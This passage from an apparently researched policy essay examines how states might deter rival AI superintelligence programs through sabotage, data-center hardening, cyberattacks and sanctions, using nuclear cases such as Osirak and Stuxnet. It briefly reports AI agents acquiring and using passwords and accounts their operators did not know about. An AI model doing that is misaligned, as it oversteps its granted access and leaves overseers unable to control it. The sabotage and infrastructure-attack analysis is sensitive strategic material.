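A saboteur might therefore harm the neighbors more than the AI program. When several gigawatts of demand disappear at once, the grid has too much power, which can force power plants to shut down and cause blackouts. PJM kept the system stable each time. After the earlier incidents, a PJM executive had worried about a sudden loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts, and the loss in 2026 was between those two figures.

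These events involved no attacks on the generators, so they are better evidence about short interruptions than about a sustained attack. In 2024, the data centers ran on their own power for several hours because they did not reconnect automatically, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*. ServerNews also notes that nobody disclosed which sites switched over in 2026, so it is unclear whether any were training large models.

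Fuel would soon become a problem. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so running Rainier at 751 megawatts would take about 4.5 million liters a day. Delivering that much would require well over a hundred large tanker trucks a day, on roads that an attacker could watch.

Some developers are building their own power plants instead. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that will get most of their power on site. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. These plants free a site from the grid but make it depend on gas. Axios also describes an off-grid site in Virginia that lost its turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and had to run on diesel.

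Like dispersal, backup power can save time. A Princeton study covered in Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* found that large data centers able to supply their own power in emergencies can open much sooner than those that rely entirely on the grid. MAIM's proponents may be right that burial is too slow, but that argument doesn't apply to backup power.

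### Copies, spare chips and computer security

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An owner can send copies to several countries in a day, though each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

Spare chips are much more expensive. If Rainier kept a tenth of its processors idle, its owner would lose about $700 million a year in rent, assuming each processor could earn as much as an H100. Most owners would do better to rent the chips out and take them back in an emergency. A government can also seize other companies' chips, as described in the earlier section on attacks, so a country's commercial data centers can act as a reserve for its most important project.

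Computer security protects against the cheapest attacks, but it slows researchers down because they can't freely connect to the internet or move files between machines. It also conflicts with dispersal. A cluster with no outside connections is hard to hack, but a training run across 23 sites needs connections between all of them. Private cables and encryption reduce the risk of hacking but don't eliminate it.

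American developers seem to have done too little to harden their systems. The 2025 critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers calls their security "shockingly lax", even at the largest companies, though it notes some signs of improvement. According to the critique, Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, partly because of their close ties to the government. If so, China could sabotage American AI through computer networks more easily than the United States could sabotage Chinese AI. However, one magazine essay is thin evidence for the whole industry, and it may be out of date.

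### What each threatener has to know

A target can't easily hide a large data center. Epoch AI tracks such sites using satellite images and building permits, and it has published a report on a Huawei site in China. Anyone can find the building, but it is much harder to find out what the chips inside it are doing.

The critique in AI Frontiers argues that chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, because new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

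A state could see a threat where there is none or miss a real one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it is racing to superintelligence. Or it might watch the big data centers and miss a new kind of model. The target can encourage the second mistake by publishing false information that makes its program look less advanced. Spying would help prevent both mistakes, but spies could also steal what they find, which gives each side another reason to keep the other out.

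Poor information about a program weakens denial more than punishment. To stop a program, the threatener has to know where the important work is happening, how far it has progressed, and where the spare chips and copies are. That information can go out of date quickly if the target can move its work between sites. It also becomes harder to get once training has finished. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can run at smaller, more numerous and less visible sites.

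A punisher only needs proof that the forbidden program exists, since it already knows where the target's ports and banks are. That proof may still be hard to get, and a government that wants allies to join its sanctions may have to show them evidence it would rather keep secret. But punishing an innocent country does less harm if the punishment is reversible, as sanctions are and the bombing of a data center is not.

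The critique is weaker on timing. It relies partly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scenario in which AI passes human abilities within minutes, hours or days, too fast for any spy agency to react. If the change takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, spies have more time to notice it, but they still have to identify the right project among many.

### Why hardening counts twice against denial

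In the earlier model, an attack is worth making only if its chance of success, q, times the harm it would prevent, D, exceeds its cost, K. With D at 80 and K at 40, the threatener attacks at q = 0.6 but not at q = 0.4.

Hardening that lowers q from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore also lowers r, the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener will act. If success is worth 100 and r stayed at 0.8, the target would gain 16 from this hardening. If the target instead expects no attack once it has hardened, it gains 48, so it would pay up to three times as much for the same protection.

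Most of the gain comes when q reaches 0.5, the point in this example at which the attack stops being worthwhile. Lowering q from 0.6 to 0.51 reduces the target's risk by only about 7 percentage points, but a slight further reduction removes the rest.

The attacker could use more missiles to raise q back to 0.6, but that would make the attack more expensive and more likely to start a war. If K rose to 50, the attack would still not be worth making.

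A real target couldn't be so sure of K and D. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the threatener fears an AI takeover and puts D at 150. That threatener would still attack at q = 0.4, because the attack would prevent an expected harm of 60. If r falls to a quarter of its old value, or 0.2, the target still has an 8% chance of losing its program. Hardening does least to discourage the governments that most fear what the program might produce.

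### What hardening leaves exposed

Hardening and concealment don't protect the target's ports, banks or cities. A government that puts all its chips under a mountain can still lose its export markets. If hardening removed the threat of sabotage completely, the punishment needed in the earlier example would rise from 58.75 to 118.75, because punishment alone would have to deter the target. But hardening would not change the threatener's ability to inflict punishment or its reasons for doing so.

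To weaken a threat of punishment, the target has to protect whatever the threatener can reach. It could stockpile rare earths, find new customers or improve security at power companies and hospitals. Each measure helps against one kind of pressure, and together they would change much of the economy. Mazarr recommends a program on that scale, with better protection for infrastructure, training for the public and plans for keeping services running in a degraded state. Such a program would take far longer than putting generators beside a data center.

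Some hardening gives the threatener new options. If a government moves its secret project from commercial data centers into a bunker, a strike on the project no longer shuts down ordinary services. The threatener can still attack the commercial sites, which remain above ground, as punishment.

The other way to weaken the threat of punishment is to finish building the AI, which might then provide the defenses. But the target remains vulnerable to punishment in the years before that.

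### A pact against hardening, or a program that can survive attack

MAIM's proponents want rival powers to agree not to harden their AI programs. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defense sites each (reduced to one in 1974), with at most 100 interceptors per site. Neither country could stop the other's missiles, so neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it started. A similar pact on AI would keep data centers vulnerable, so that nobody could expect to build superintelligence without being stopped.

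Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could escape retaliation by attacking first. The ABM Treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, while a pact against hardening would protect each side's ability to attack first.

Such a pact would also be harder to check. Missile-defense sites need large radars, and American satellites found an illegal Soviet one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Satellites could probably also find a large tunnel or a missile battery beside a data center, but they couldn't count copies of a model's weights or see how well a company protects its passwords. If the pact covered backup power and dispersal, governments would have to stop companies from doing things that help them open data centers sooner.

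Computer security presents the most awkward choice. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest of the five security levels often used for AI developers, which is meant to resist even the most capable states, so that rivals could see what was happening and disable a dangerous project with software instead of missiles. A slightly lower level might still keep out ordinary criminals. But governments' hacking tools sometimes leak. In 2017, hackers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks others used them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

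If the United States and China agreed not to defend their data centers against each other, both would also be more exposed to other countries. American data centers, for example, would be easier for Russia or Iran to hit. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 largely because it wanted defenses against smaller missile powers. China might also see little reason to sign, since the strike model suggests that it would have much more trouble attacking American sites than the United States would have attacking Chinese ones.

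The alternative is to make sabotage futile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The goal is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it down. This is denial in Snyder's original sense, but aimed at the saboteur. The United States would protect what it has so that a rival would see that an attack was not worth attempting.

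In the Rideout strategy, resilience lowers q for anyone who attacks the United States, while better defenses against AI-enabled weapons lower D, the harm the United States could suffer if a rival succeeds. If D falls from 80 to 50, even an attack with q = 0.6 prevents an expected harm of only 30. That is less than K, which is 40, so the United States no longer has a reason to attack. If China did the same, neither side would have much reason to attack the other.

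Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises between countries not to attack each other's AI programs. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single advance letting one country dominate the rest. If he is wrong, a rival's defenses may not lower D by much, and the rival may still be tempted to attack.

Rideout has another drawback if the main danger is an AI that nobody controls. Defenses against foreign sabotage also protect a reckless project, and they could make it harder for the project's own government to stop it. Colgan and colleagues worry that backup generators, which would keep a site running through an attack on the grid, could also interfere with an emergency shutdown. A government could reduce this problem by installing its own way to switch a site off, but a saboteur might then manage to use it.

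Rideout still looks easier to put into practice than a pact against hardening, because companies are already building some of what it needs. A state that mainly fears a rival's dominance should probably prefer Rideout. For a state that fears losing control of AI, Rideout is safe only if there is some other way to stop a dangerous project, such as inspections or an agreement to slow down.

### AI-aided cyberattack and defense

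AI could change how well any of these defenses work. An AI system that finds software flaws quickly could shorten the months of preparation that a serious cyberattack usually takes. An AI agent could also act as an unwitting insider. Colgan and colleagues write that AI agents have already acquired and used passwords and accounts that their operators didn't know about. An attacker who took control of such an agent might gain access that nobody had thought to revoke.

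A developer can use the same tools to find and repair flaws in its own code before an attacker sees the code. If the developer leads the race, its most advanced model can also help defend the program, so cyberattacks may become less effective as the program approaches success. A threatener that is behind could try to steal the model to close the gap, but it would have to get in before the defenses improve.

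Defenders will find it much harder to make cyberattacks pointless than missile strikes, because an attacker loses less by launching a cyberattack. With D at 80 and K at 40, a missile strike stops being worthwhile once q falls below 50%. If a covert cyberattack has a K of only 5, the target has to push q below about 6%. At a q of 20%, the threatener still gains from trying a cyberattack, but the target keeps at least an 80% chance of finishing, so it would probably continue despite the attacks.

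If AI helps attackers more than defenders and raises that q from 0.2 to 0.5, sabotage through computer networks becomes a serious obstacle, but its success is still far from the near-certainty that denial alone requires. If AI helps defenders more, denial depends more on physical attacks, which are more dangerous for the side making the threat.

The threat of cyberattacks as punishment may be harder to weaken. A government can give its best tools and people to a handful of AI companies, but an attacker can choose the weakest of the country's thousands of power companies, hospitals and water systems, many of which have old equipment and small budgets. Even if AI eventually helps defend all of them, the best-funded laboratories are likely to get that help first, so for a time the AI program would be well protected while much of the country remained vulnerable.

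## What attacks and sanctions did to nuclear programs

As far as is publicly known, no state has attacked another's AI program to stop it from building more capable AI. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons programs, which states have bombed, sabotaged and sanctioned since the 1940s. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which most recent programs have made in centrifuges. Making either material requires large plants that take years to build.

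### When states chose to attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Such cases were much more likely when there had been earlier violence between the two countries, and when the country seeking the bomb had a highly autocratic government. The study found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

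A team reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier violence, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online index of replications. The rerun did not test whether the researchers had classified the cases correctly.

The finding about the expected consequences of an attack is harder to accept, because fear of them did hold several governments back. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the Kennedy administration considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's program. The United States decided against attacking, partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and did the same with North Korea in 1994. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta,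 but India called it off at the last minute because officials feared condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback".

Costs can stop particular attacks without showing up as a general pattern across all the cases. The targets in the study had no nuclear weapons, so few of them could threaten the attacker with anything close to destruction. An attack on American or Chinese data centers would have a much higher K (the cost of acting in the earlier model) than any case in these data. In Fuhrmann's survey, only Iraq fired at a nuclear-armed country's nuclear plant, and its Scud missiles missed Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991.

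### How much time the attacks bought

The same two researchers later examined how 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 affected the programs they targeted. The peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. The wartime attacks did less, because bombs often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were.

The Allied campaign against the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway shows that even one site could require repeated attacks. The plant made heavy water, which the German program needed for its reactors. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Fuhrmann writes that Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943 and set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water out by ferry in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

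In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but left others untouched, partly because the United States didn't know they existed. A US cruise missile attack in January 1993 badly damaged Iraq's work on one method of enriching uranium. United Nations inspectors had been working in Iraq for well over a year by then, which may have helped the Americans choose a target.

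The researchers count only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The finding that peacetime attacks cause a modest delay therefore rests on two cases, and historians disagree about one of them. Few cases support the finding that attacks worked best long before a bomb was close, but the AI strike model described earlier gives the same result for attacks on chip supply. Early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law, because the attacker can't claim to face an imminent threat.

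### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, published in International Security, that Iraq wanted to learn how to run a more suitable reactor, in case it could later get one that inspectors didn't monitor, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a National Interest article that summarizes her research, calls the political push for a bomb before the attack "inconsistent at best".

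The raid gave Iraq a stronger motive to build a bomb but left it with a harder and slower technical route. Braut-Hegghammer's article *Revisiting Osirak*, based on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed. The Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq into more clandestine uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon when the Gulf War interrupted this work in 1991.

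The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Arms Control Wonk also quotes, thinks the raid did not substantially delay Iraq and may even have sped it up. Defenders of the raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Nobody knows what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, so neither side can prove its case. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) points out that part of any delay may also have come from France's refusal to help Iraq's nuclear program after the raid. Losing that supplier could have set Iraq back more than losing the reactor did.

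It is clearer that the raid made the program more secret. Inspectors had been able to visit Osirak, but much of the later program was unknown to them and to the American planners who chose targets in 1991.

Israel's second raid turned out differently. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and there is no confirmed evidence that it ever rebuilt.

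Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that both raids succeeded because each target had put its facilities in one place. In a brief for International Security, Braut-Hegghammer considers how far each program had come. A state that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find anyone to sell it the equipment. But once a state has mastered the technology, it can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have career reasons to do so. An attack might even persuade such a state to build a weapon it had been undecided about.

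Syria fits this account better than Iraq does. Iraq also relied on one foreign-built reactor in 1981, yet it started again in secret after the attack. It had oil money, and ten years passed before a war stopped its program. Syria was poorer, and its civil war began less than four years after the raid, so it might have given up the project anyway. The two cases suggest that destroying a program's only important site can delay the program without determining whether the target will try again. By Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning, the United States and China would be among the states most likely to rebuild their AI programs, since both have mastered the technology and have powerful companies with a stake in it.

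### Iran's buried sites

Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that bombing Iran would probably accomplish less than bombing Iraq or Syria had. Iran had spread its program over several sites, might be hiding others, and had enough of its own engineers to rebuild. They also thought an attack was less likely because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. In 2024, the two countries exchanged missile strikes and air raids. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22.

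The United States dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, twelve of them on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant about 80 meters inside a mountain. It aimed at the plant's ventilation shafts, the same kind of opening that a buried data center would need for cooling. It didn't use these bombs at Isfahan, where American officials believed tunnels held much of Iran's enriched uranium. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, reportedly told senators that the tunnels were too deep.

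Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months, while the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt an industry. American leaders also had an interest in announcing a success.

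The strikes destroyed a great deal of Iran's machinery, but afterward inspectors could no longer check what Iran still had, and the attackers knew less about it than before. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel attacked. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran then suspended cooperation, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it had had no access to this material for five months. Satellite images from 2025 also showed construction continuing inside another mountain, near the Natanz enrichment plant.

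Eight months after the June ceasefire, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. That war had wider aims, so it doesn't prove that the first strikes failed. But a threatener that bombs an AI program should probably plan on having to strike again, possibly with poorer information.

### What Stuxnet destroyed

Covert sabotage avoided some of these problems but did much less damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Natanz. It changed the speed of the rotors until machines broke, and hid the changes from the operators.

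The Christian Science Monitor reported that Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009 and that Iran had taken about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%, out of use by the following February. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) identified the Stuxnet worm as a possible cause. They were cautious because these centrifuges often broke on their own, though not usually in such numbers.

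Iran's centrifuges broke down often, which gave Stuxnet some cover, and a saboteur would have the same advantage in an AI cluster. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, mostly because of hardware faults. An attacker could hide some extra failures among these, but not too many.

Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium, according to a follow-up analysis quoted in Iran Times and reported in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The plant's efficiency also recovered. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), the think tank behind these studies, measured how much enriched uranium the plant produced from each unit of uranium fed in. The ratio in October 2011 was about the same as in the summer of 2009, just before the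 worm arrived, and it had been higher at times in between.

Losing the centrifuges may have harmed Iran's program more than losing the uranium they would have enriched. The think tank estimated that Iran might have the materials to build only 12,000 to 15,000 of these centrifuges, according to Iran Times. Iran had deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, so losing another 1,000 in the attack left it with materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. A similar attack on GPUs would do the most harm to a developer that couldn't buy replacements.

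Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studied the case, concluded that Stuxnet showed the limits of cyberattacks more than their power. He argues that complex cyberweapons are hard to build and easier to defend against than people generally think, and that they help strong states against weak ones only marginally. He also thinks states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is working, because neither side then wants to risk open force. If he is right, rival AI powers might well sabotage each other, but their attacks would probably be too small to make either side stop developing AI.

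Lindsay has since argued that Stuxnet is better understood as part of a series of secret campaigns over two decades, according to a Hertie School event announcement. If so, the number of broken centrifuges understates what sabotage achieved, because each operation could also gather information for the next. Even so, Iran had far more enriched uranium in 2025 than in 2009, and it was enriched to a much higher level.

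### Sanctions imposed and sanctions feared

Sanctions look even weaker if one counts only those imposed on programs already under way. These stopped 3 of 22 programs, or about 14%, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. The failures include American sanctions on South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

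*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that sanctions worked mostly by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programs, an effect missed by counting only the existing programs that sanctions stopped. In the 1970s the US Congress passed laws that penalized countries seeking nuclear weapons, which made the threat of sanctions much more credible. States that depended heavily on the United States then decided not to start programs. The states that started anyway had little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions seldom stopped them.

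Suppose 20 states want a bomb and 15 of them depend on American trade or protection. The threat of sanctions keeps all 15 from starting. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. A study of only imposed sanctions would find a 20% success rate, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 states. This is a selection problem, because states deterred by the threat never start a program to observe.

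Sanctions can also get too much credit, because some states may have given up on the bomb for other reasons. If ten of the 15 states that depended on the United States had lost interest for other reasons, the policy would have stopped at most five. Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested this in his doctoral thesis (Miller 2014), using statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that dependent states have been less likely to pursue the bomb since the sanctions policy began. If states everywhere had lost interest, dependence on the United States shouldn't have mattered. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Miller.

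Other changes came at about the same time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their restrictions a few years later. In a review included in Saunders and colleagues, Fuhrmann notes that Miller's pattern appears whether or not the calculation includes treaty membership, but he suspects that the treaty may explain some of the change after 1976. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, says it is difficult to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the new export restrictions. That matters for AI because the export restrictions were denial, while sanctions on trade and aid were punishment.

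Imposed sanctions sometimes worked on states that hadn't expected them. South Korea and Taiwan began their nuclear programs before the new sanctions laws, so they hadn't planned for the risk of losing American support. A country with a growing AI program could be in the same position today, because no law now provides for sanctions on countries that build superintelligence. A new threat of sanctions might stop some programs already under way, but only in countries that need the United States. China trades heavily with the United States, but it doesn't rely on American troops or aid as South Korea does. Miller's evidence suggests that American sanctions could more easily keep an ally or a Gulf state from joining the race than make China leave it.

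Miller warned in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that Washington had undermined its assurances to countries that comply. Sanctions on Iraq continued after it dismantled its weapons programs. Libya gave up its program in exchange for sanctions relief, and eight years later NATO bombing helped overthrow its leader. The United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet. A government considering limits on its AI could reasonably take these cases into account.

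Rewards have the opposite problem, which is that a country may expect to receive them whatever it does. Andrew Coe, in the reviews by Saunders and colleagues, argues that this is why offers failed to sway France and Pakistan. The American chip sales to China described earlier have the same problem.

Selection also affects the record of attacks. States usually bombed programs they thought they could damage, and did not attack those of China and North Korea, so the measured delays probably overstate what attacks on harder targets would achieve. Some states may also have decided not to seek nuclear weapons because they expected an attack. Miller's work offers some evidence of how often sanctions deterred a program before it began, but there is no comparable study of the threat of bombing. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence of how denial damages programs than of how it deters them.

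### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

| Feature | Nuclear programs | AI programs | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, visible plant | Reactors and enrichment halls | Data centers and chip factories | Yes, though satellites can't show what the chips are doing |
| Slow replacement | Years for a reactor | Months or years for a site; years for a chip factory | Mostly |
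| Foreign suppliers | France for Iraq; North Korea for Syria | Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch firms | Yes, especially for China |
| Copying | Workers must produce every kilogram of material | Owners can copy weights in hours | No |
| Ownership | Mostly state agencies | Mostly private firms | No |
| Civilian use | Some power and research reactors | Most large data centers | Partly |
| Retaliation | Nearly all targets lacked nuclear weapons | The United States and China have them | No |
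| Time to the goal | Often a decade or more | Possibly a few years | No |

An attacker could hope to destroy Iran's enriched uranium, but it can't expect to find every copy of a model's weights. A bomb also takes roughly the same amount of enriched uranium from year to year, while better algorithms could let an AI developer catch up using fewer chips than it lost.

Shorter timescales favor the attacker. Iran has worked on enrichment since the 1980s, so a delay of one or two years changed little. The same delay could erase an AI developer's entire lead. A backlash like Iraq's might also come too late to matter, since Iraq took several years to build its secret program after the attack on Osirak.

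Private ownership could make an AI program easier to discourage. Saddam Hussein could order his scientists to start again, but a company's engineers could take jobs abroad. If the government then took over the work, it might lack some of the people who knew how to do it.

Civilian use did not protect Osirak or the Iranian power plant at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s. Neither reactor was supplying homes with electricity, so an attack on a commercial data center would interrupt services for far more people than those attacks did.

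The biggest limit on the comparison with AI programs is that the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the United States could attack Iran's nuclear program, without risking their own destruction.

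## Which threat gives less reason to act first

A standoff over AI is stable if neither side gains by attacking or racing now instead of waiting. A severe, believable threat can still leave the standoff unstable, because the reasons for carrying it out at all may also be reasons for carrying it out now.

The concept comes from the early nuclear age. Freedman, in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, recounts how analysts at RAND showed in the mid-1950s that a well-designed first strike on an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave it unable to retaliate. That would have given each superpower a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Missile submarines removed most of that reason, because missiles hidden at sea would still be usable if their owner waited.

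### The classical case for denial

Most classic studies consider denial more reliable than punishment, according to Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), a RAND paper. Troops in the path of an invasion show that the defender values the territory. A threat to retaliate is easier to doubt, because the aggressor can convince itself that the defender won't risk a wider war.

Denial also has practical advantages. *Beyond deterrence* notes that exercises can show an adversary what a defense can do, whereas a willingness to punish is hard to convey in advance. A defense also works without anyone identifying the attacker. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) points out that the trigger leaves little room for misunderstanding, because the defending force goes into action when an invader runs into it.

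How provocative denial is depends on how the defender plans to fight. Strategists often consider it also less provocative than punishment, since infantry dug in on its own soil threatens only people who cross the border. But War on the Rocks' *Kill ’Em All?* discusses proposals for the United States to prepare to destroy hundreds of Chinese vessels, or thousands of Russian armored vehicles, within days, and warns that such plans could backfire. One likely reason is that weapons meant to win in the first few days give both sides a motive to fire early.

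### When denial means attacking

Some of these advantages disappear when the threatener has to attack the target's AI program. The threatener can display missiles in exercises, but it can't display a hidden flaw in the target's software that way.

The trigger for using force changes even more. An invading army starts the fight by crossing a border, but an AI program does nothing comparable, so the threatener's government must decide from intelligence reports that the program has gone too far. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and call the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

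The classical argument about willingness holds up better. A threat to attack is credible if attacking would serve the threatener's own interests. In the earlier model, this means that the expected harm the attack prevents, qD, exceeds its cost, K. But while soldiers who are willing to fight an invader have no reason to start before the invasion, a saboteur may have a reason to act early, because its chance of stopping the program could be shrinking.

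### The closing window

Suppose an attack would succeed with a chance of 0.6 today, and of 0.4 once the target has hardened its program. The threatener isn't sure that the program is dangerous, and puts the chance that it is at s. It can attack now, or wait until it knows. If an attack would still be worthwhile later, the threatener does better to attack now when

K(1 − s) < s(0.6 − 0.4)D

The left side is the expected loss from attacking a program that would have turned out to be harmless. The right side is what the threatener loses by waiting if the program turns out to be dangerous. If hardening did not reduce the attack's chance of success, the right side would be zero and the threatener would always do better to wait for more evidence.

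With K at 40 and D at 150, the threatener attacks now if it is at least 57% sure of the danger. With D at 80, attacking the hardened program would no longer be worthwhile, so the threatener must attack now or not at all, and it attacks if it is more than 83% sure. These figures assume that the threatener learns whether the danger is real before the program succeeds. If the target might finish first, the threatener has even less reason to wait.

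The target can also work out that its program is most vulnerable during construction, so it has reason to harden its facilities early, before anyone suspects the project, and to hide the work. It might even strike first. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, includes attacks on the adversary's offensive capabilities among the ways to protect an AI program, though he warns that they could set off a major war. A hacking unit or missile base that exists to destroy data centers would be an obvious choice for such an attack.

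Both governments would be better off with a deal that avoided the attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard account of why such deals can fail even when both sides have complete information. They can fail because a state that is growing stronger can't commit to keeping today's bargain once it is strong enough to break it.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and one is about to fall behind. If it fights now, the war destroys 20 and leaves each side with 40. If it waits a year, its rival will be strong enough to leave it only 1 a year from then on. Even if the rival hands over the entire 10 in the first year, the declining state gets only 19 in total, so it fights. An even split would have given each of them 50, but nothing would have made the rival honor it once it became stronger.

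Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added uncertainty to this account in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state decides whether to build up its power, and its adversary might not notice. If the adversary is certain to notice, the threat of preventive war discourages the buildup and there is peace. Otherwise, the state is tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is done. Knowing this, the adversary may attack on inconclusive evidence. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

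They also found that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to be fought against a state that wasn't arming at all. The same is true in the AI example. If better weapons raised the chance that an attack today succeeds from 0.6 to 0.9, a threatener with D at 80 would attack when it was 56% sure the program was dangerous, instead of 83%, so it could be accepting a 44% chance of attacking a harmless program. Better means of sabotage therefore strengthen deterrence by denial but also lower the standard of evidence for war.

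### How big a shift AI would bring

Powell's problem is worst when a shift in power is large and sudden. If the declining state in the example weakened only a little each year, its rival could make up for each year's loss by giving it a slightly larger share, and the declining state would gain nothing by fighting.

Mazarr, who thinks superintelligence will come gradually, expects that kind of shift from AI. Scientists will still have to test discoveries and factories will have to make products, so many advantages will take years to arrive. By his reading, most accounts of Chinese official thinking suggest that officials see a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. But he concedes that a single obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change these attitudes quickly.

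Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons will go on protecting weaker states, and gives the example of North Korea. The United States has not been able to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons, even though North Korea has 7% of the American population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. To disarm a stronger nuclear power, an AI-enabled attacker would have to get thousands of uncertain steps right at the first attempt, without being able to rehearse them all under real conditions. Fearon adds that if both sides could penetrate each other's military networks, leaders might trust their own complicated plans less, which could make them slightly more peaceful.

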